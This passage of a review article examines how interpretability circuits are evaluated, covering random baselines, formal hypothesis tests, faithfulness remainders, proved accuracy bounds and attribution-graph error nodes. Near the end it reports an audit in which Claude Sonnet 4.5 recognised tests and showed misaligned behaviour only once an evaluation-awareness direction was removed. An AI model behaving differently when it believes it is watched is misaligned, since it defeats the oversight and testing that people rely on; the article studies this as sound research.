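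The two results are compatible. Repeating one procedure that finds working circuits seems to produce variants of the same mechanism, while varying the procedure, without requiring every circuit to work, produces circuits with little in common. A direct test would be to collect small circuits from many procedures, keep those that pass the same faithfulness and removal tests, and compare them on the same prompts.

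### Comparing a circuit with random ones

If random circuits of the same size score as well as the chosen one, its score is no evidence that the researcher found anything. A researcher can draw B random circuits and calculate how surprising the chosen circuit's score would be if it were just another draw:

**p = (1 + number of random circuits that score at least as well) / (B + 1)**

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this standard formula for a related comparison. If none of 100 random circuits scores as well as the chosen one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

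All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. This is a weak test, because the researchers didn't require the random edges to connect. A small random set of edges will often contain no route from the input to the output, and a circuit without such a route can't do anything.

Comparing a circuit with random ones is fairer when they match in more than size. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched Pythia-410M for attention heads that respond to how often two symbols appear in a prompt. They then tested the heads on an ordinary-language task, where the model reads sixteen reports and says whether more of them support one state (such as an item being open) or its opposite. Zeroing eight of the selected heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random sets of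 eight, with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, lowered it by 0.8 points. Because the layers matched, the selected heads can't have done more damage just by being in more important layers.

Sampling random circuits is still a poor way to find a serious rival. A model could have thousands of working circuits, but 100 random draws would miss them all if they made up a tiny enough share of all possible circuits. Serious rivals are more likely to come from another discovery method or another run of the same one.

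Researchers can also run the same discovery method on a network with random weights. If it finds equally faithful circuits there, its success on the trained model doesn't show that training produced the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper demonstrates the problem with simple classifiers that read a sentence's sentiment from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers applied to copies of BERT with random weights.

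### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi and colleagues turned several of these checks into formal tests. Three are strict and check whether the circuit is ideal. The other two compare the circuit with random ones, and the researcher can adjust how hard they are to pass.

| Test | What a circuit has to do to pass | Assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (within 10 points) | Ignores how large the differences are |
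| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with scores unrelated to the intact model's | Treats any remaining relation as information about the task |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as edges on randomly added paths | Assumes that the random paths are unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | Be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits | Depends on how large the random circuits are |
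| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than at least 90% of random circuits | Depends on where the random circuits come from |

The equivalence test can give odd results because it ignores the size of the differences. A circuit fails if it scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores 3 above the model on half of the prompts and 3 below on the other half.

In the strict tests, a circuit passes unless the data show that it breaks the rule. A small set of prompts makes passing easier because it is less likely to reveal a violation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence or independence test.

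They ran the strict tests on six circuits. Two belong to small transformers that Tracr compiled, one that calculates the proportion of x's and one that reverses a sequence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
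| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The results for the compiled circuits suggest that the tests can identify a correct circuit, at least in a simple model. The induction and docstring circuits did better than the two from GPT-2 small, but they come from much smaller transformers, where a researcher has less to miss.

Shi and colleagues compared the four circuits from trained models with random circuits, which they built from complete paths between input and output so that the parts were always connected. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than those containing 30 per cent.

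A random circuit that contains 90 per cent of the model can still be easy to beat, because missing one essential edge can ruin it. If a task needs 20 particular edges, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being included, the random circuit will contain all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). Shi and colleagues use similar reasoning to test whether the proposed circuit is the only way to do the task. If it is, a random circuit should be as faithful only when it contains the entire proposed circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit did, which suggests that parts of the docstring circuit have substitutes.

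All four circuits also passed the partial necessity test against random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model and so could share edges with it.

A model with backup routes may have no circuit that passes all three strict tests. In the two-route example, one route alone fails the independence test, and the two routes together fail the minimality test. A circuit can therefore fail one of these tests because the model has redundant routes rather than because the researcher made a mistake.

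### Searching for rivals directly

Before naming one circuit as responsible for a task, a researcher can look for others that score as well. The researcher can run the search several times on fresh prompts, using at least two discovery methods, and cut the resulting circuits to the same size. Scoring all of them on the same new prompts, with two kinds of replacement activation, shows whether the top circuit still scores highest. If the ranking changes, or the differences are within chance variation, the scores don't establish that one circuit is best.

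Candidate circuits with similar scores may still share a core, and a claim about that core is safer than a claim about any one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 57 to 82 per cent of the edges common to all the word bands reappeared in all three runs, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges found for only one band. Keeping only the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

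## Interpreting the unexplained remainder

The IOI circuit's score of 87 per cent leaves 13 per cent unexplained, or 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit may well lack part of the mechanism, but the test itself can also produce a gap of this size, so the remainder does not necessarily show how much of the mechanism is missing.

### What the missing 13 per cent can be

Sampling noise is the easiest cause to check. Suppose the gap between model and circuit has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average gap is 2/√100, or 0.2, so a measured gap of 0.46 is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.02, and noise can't explain a gap of that size. More test prompts won't correct errors in the replacement averages, so the researcher also has to repeat the test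 with a larger reference set.

The ablation may also have done damage. For example, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* predicts that a circuit will score very badly under zero ablation and very well under resampling if some components outside it send the same signal on every prompt. To detect such damage, a researcher can keep the circuit fixed, change the replacement and recompute the empty circuit's value each time. If the gap shrinks while the empty circuit's value stays the same, the old replacement was probably causing damage. If the empty circuit's value also improves, the new replacement may be supplying part of the answer.

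If the gap survives both checks, the circuit probably lacks information that the model uses. The researcher can then add components from outside the circuit one at a time, each time choosing the one that closes the most of the gap, and plot the score after each addition. A large jump suggests a missing component, while a slow climb over hundreds of additions suggests many small paths, as with Hanna and Mueller's garden-path circuits. Some components have no effect until another is present, so adding whole groups, such as all the heads in a layer, is also worthwhile.

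Finally, the 0.46 gap may be the net result of larger errors that partly cancel. If the circuit scores too high on some prompts and too low on others, the average absolute gap will be well above 0.46. But errors can also cancel within each prompt, when the circuit lacks both parts that raise the score and parts that lower it. The absolute gap will then be small as well, so the researcher has to restore the two kinds of parts separately to measure their effects. Removing the IOI circuit's two negative name movers raised its logit difference by 1.45, about three times the 0.46 gap. A circuit that left them out could therefore also have lacked helpful heads that contribute 1.45 without its score falling.

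These causes can occur together. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of nodes was enough to change the IOI circuit's score by far more than 13 points, so further tests are needed before attributing the whole gap to missing heads.

### Why percentages don't add up

A faithfulness score compares the performance of two systems. Scoring two parts of a model separately and then together shows that the score doesn't divide the model into shares.

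| How parts A and B combine | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The task needs both | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Each adds half | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues call these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. The separate scores add up to the joint score only for the ADDER gate. In the AND gate, whichever part a researcher adds second appears to contribute everything. Averaging over both orders would give each part 50 per cent in all three gates, so averaging would hide the difference between the gates.

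A score of 87 per cent doesn't mean that researchers know 87 per cent of the mechanism. A circuit can score 100 per cent and still lack an entire backup route. If a task needs 20 parts, a circuit with 19 of them can score 0 per cent.

A rise in faithfulness from 87 to 93 per cent does not necessarily mean progress. On the IOI scale, six points is a logit difference of 0.21, and a researcher could gain that much by dropping a head that hinders the task, which would make the circuit a worse description of the model.

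*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* gives a more extreme example. The researchers compared the known circuits of artificial models with altered versions of the same size. In one model, the circuit with worse held-out agreement scored better under zero ablation in 72 per cent of the comparisons, and in those cases its agreement with the model was lower by an average of 61 percentage points. Under resampling, the worse circuit scored better in only 1 per cent of the comparisons for the same model. A six-point gain is better evidence of progress if it also appears with a second kind of replacement and the average absolute gap shrinks.

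### Finding a computation and explaining it

Much of what nobody understands about the IOI circuit contributes to its 87 per cent score. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand, among other things, the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or the effects of the MLP layers and normalization. All of these keep running during the test, so their effects count towards the score. A circuit made entirely of unexplained heads could score 100 per cent. The score is evidence about where the computation happens, which a researcher can know without knowing how it works.

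A test measures an explanation only if its result depends on that explanation. Causal scrubbing meets this condition by swapping activations only where the explanation implies the swap shouldn't affect performance. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes another method, in which researchers predict a feature's activations from a written description, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and check whether the model still performs well. Suppose a circuit scores 87 per cent with its own heads running and 40 per cent when predicted activations replace their outputs. The researcher has then found most of what the task needs but explained much less of it.

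Scores for written descriptions can mislead too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) discusses a feature that responds to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". That explanation catches all the cases where the feature is active, but it also predicts activity in many places where the feature is inactive.

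They also point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could reproduce every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature. Such an autoencoder would leave no remainder, but it would just be a lookup table and would give no insight into the model.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a circuit matches the model perfectly on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and recovers nothing on the remaining one. Its average score is 99.9 per cent. If the model does something dangerous on that one prompt, the circuit may contain none of the mechanism responsible.

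An average score of 87 per cent could mean that the circuit scores 87 per cent on every prompt, or that it works perfectly on 87 per cent of prompts and fails completely on the rest. It can also fail completely on more than 13 per cent of prompts, because single-prompt scores can go above 100. If a fifth of the prompts score 0 and the others score 108.75, the average is still 87.

A random sample of 1,000 prompts will miss a failure that affects 1 prompt in 1,000 about 37 per cent of the time, and a researcher needs 2,995 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the sample resembles the prompts the model will receive in use. If a behaviour depends on a phrase that the researcher's templates never produce, no number of prompts from those templates will reveal it. A search for worst-case prompts may find such a phrase, but it can't rule one out.

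### Lost performance as training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to put lost performance on a more meaningful scale by expressing it as an equivalent amount of training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. They then replaced the residual stream at one layer, about five sixths of the way through the model, with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well GPT-4 still predicted text.

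The autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on the usual scale, where 0 per cent is the loss after setting the residual stream to zero. But with the autoencoder in place, the model's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The two figures differ so much because zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed up to that layer. This raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference between the zeroed and intact models. Small improvements in a good model's loss, however, take a great deal of extra training. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and the zeroed one a loss of 12.0. Recovering 98.2 per cent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. If training a model to a loss of 2.0 takes ten times as much compute as training it to 2.18, the remaining 1.8 per cent accounts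 for 90 per cent of the training compute.

The 10 per cent figure doesn't mean that the autoencoder captures 10 per cent of GPT-4's knowledge, because a model with a damaged layer can have the same average loss as a model with less training but fail on different text. Converting from loss to compute requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which few people outside the large developers have. The conversion suits general text prediction better than a narrow task like IOI, where performance may not improve steadily with training.

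Some of the remainder may also persist however large the autoencoder is. When the team modelled how reconstruction error falls as autoencoders grow, the formula fitted much better with a constant term for irreducible error. They suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise, which would be much harder for an autoencoder to capture.

### Proved lower bounds on accuracy

A proof can turn the unexplained remainder into a limit on how badly the model could perform. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

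The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights. The programs assume that any part of the model the explanation doesn't cover takes the values that would lower accuracy the most, which the researchers call a pessimal ablation.

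The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs and needs no explanation of how the model works. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work. One checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because a property of these models guarantees that success on those inputs carries over to related ones. The table gives average results for several proofs. "Unexplained dimensions" is how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model fully, given the explanation.

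| What the proof does | Guaranteed accuracy | Computing steps | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Uses the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Uses the full explanation, without one method for tightening the bound | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
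| Uses the full explanation with cruder approximations | 28.3% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row. With the 70.2 per cent bound, the proof can't rule out a mistake on up to 29.8 per cent of inputs, although the models err on only about 0.08 per cent. This gap is accuracy that the explanation doesn't establish, unlike the 13 per cent in the IOI result, which measures what the circuit fails to reproduce.

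An ordinary ablation that set the unexplained, word-order-dependent part of attention to zero left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93 per cent. A researcher testing a circuit would discard that part based on this result, but a proof has to account for the most harm it could do on any input.

Worst-case error bounds also grow faster than typical errors as components are added. If 100 components each have an error of 0.01 in a random direction, the total will typically be about 0.1, but it could be as large as 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice, and suggest arguments about typical cases as a possible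 replacement for worst-case guarantees.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations produced by any other method. A tighter bound counts as greater accuracy and a shorter proof as greater simplicity. Improving one usually worsens the other, so a good explanation allows a better combination of the two. This grading method avoids rewarding a circuit simply for containing more of the model. So far, however, the published bounds for the largest-number task are for models far simpler than GPT-2 small.

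### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) included the remainder in their description of the computation. They trained a network of sparse features to imitate a model's MLP layers. When these features replaced the MLP layers, an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next word as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team used only those that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

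To study a single prompt, the team calculates the difference between each MLP layer's real output and its imitation, and adds it back as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original, so comparing their outputs would show no remainder. The remainder appears instead in the team's attribution graph, a diagram of the computation, as error nodes that send signals to other nodes but have no inputs to explain them.

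Two scores measure how much the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the prompt, with extra weight on nodes that strongly influence the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

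The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a route. If 80 per cent of the input at each step comes from features or the prompt, only 64 per cent of the influence over two steps is free of errors (0.8 × 0.8). An older design, which imitates each layer separately, scored 0.78 for completeness on the same prompt but 0.37 for replacement. Its routes tend to be longer, so errors can enter at more points.

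Removing nodes to make a graph readable enlarges the remainder, because the removed nodes then count as errors. For another prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

Error nodes show where an explanation breaks down, which a single percentage does not. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a request in scrambled letters for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The features were learned from ordinary text and probably didn't fit this input well. An average over ordinary prompts would poorly estimate the unexplained remainder on such a request.

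The scores still leave out some of what the team doesn't understand. The team holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model attends to one word instead of another, and the error nodes don't include this gap. For example, Haiku answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model picked 1945 as the correct answer.

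Features can also produce the correct output without reproducing the model's mechanism. The team tested for this by changing features and comparing the effects in the original model with the graph's predictions. The predicted and measured effects of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72, but the predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change.

### What a partial explanation is worth

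Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that partial explanations are useful and should be judged by what they make possible. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team describes its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as loss recovered, and found that it couldn't say what a lower but non-zero error meant. The team now wants researchers to judge even ambitious projects by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

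The DeepMind team's main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had only a limited understanding of the mechanism. The DeepMind team concludes that "we do not need to achieve deep understanding to do impactful work".

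This is good evidence that researchers can change a model usefully without understanding it fully. It is weaker evidence for the value of partial circuits, because the researchers found the direction by comparing two prompts and didn't need a circuit.

The IOI circuit offers a more direct test. Wang and colleagues used it to design prompts that should confuse the model by repeating both names, as the later DoubleIO prompts do. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. The figure was 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated John's name instead, so the longer text wasn't the cause. The circuit therefore supported a correct prediction about the full model, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without it.

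Partial circuits can also guide edits. In the weight-sparse study, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned mappings between the two models' activations. They found a signal in the sparse model's circuit that indicates whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark. When they changed this signal and mapped the change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar edit targeting the model's choice between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect.

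Leo Gao, the lead author of that study, still argues for aiming at full understanding. He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, and warns that "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working". He expects knowledge of why a safety method works to carry over better than the method alone to future AI systems, which may differ greatly from current ones. He also writes that the strictest available tests give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Researchers use weaker tests because they can still measure progress, so a high percentage partly reflects the choice of an easier test.

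Gross and colleagues advocate bounding what remains unexplained. They want formal proofs about how a particular model behaves across all its inputs, and argue that these proofs must be short to be practical for large models. Their results show that this is difficult, since even the 95.3 per cent guarantee allows a failure rate far above 1 in 1,000.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that a human can answer a question about a model with certainty, because that would require showing that "there's no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer". The commenter thinks that self-repair and negative heads make even less rigorous arguments difficult in practice, but still wants the more ambitious research to continue because it may carry over better to future systems.

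The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. If a partial circuit predicts that a model will fail on certain prompts, or that an edit will change its answer, researchers can test the prediction by running the full model. If the prediction holds, the remainder doesn't matter much. But successful tests on some prompts can't show that a model will never behave in a certain way, because the parts the circuit leaves out could produce that behaviour. To support that claim, researchers would need to explain the remainder or establish a limit on what it can do.
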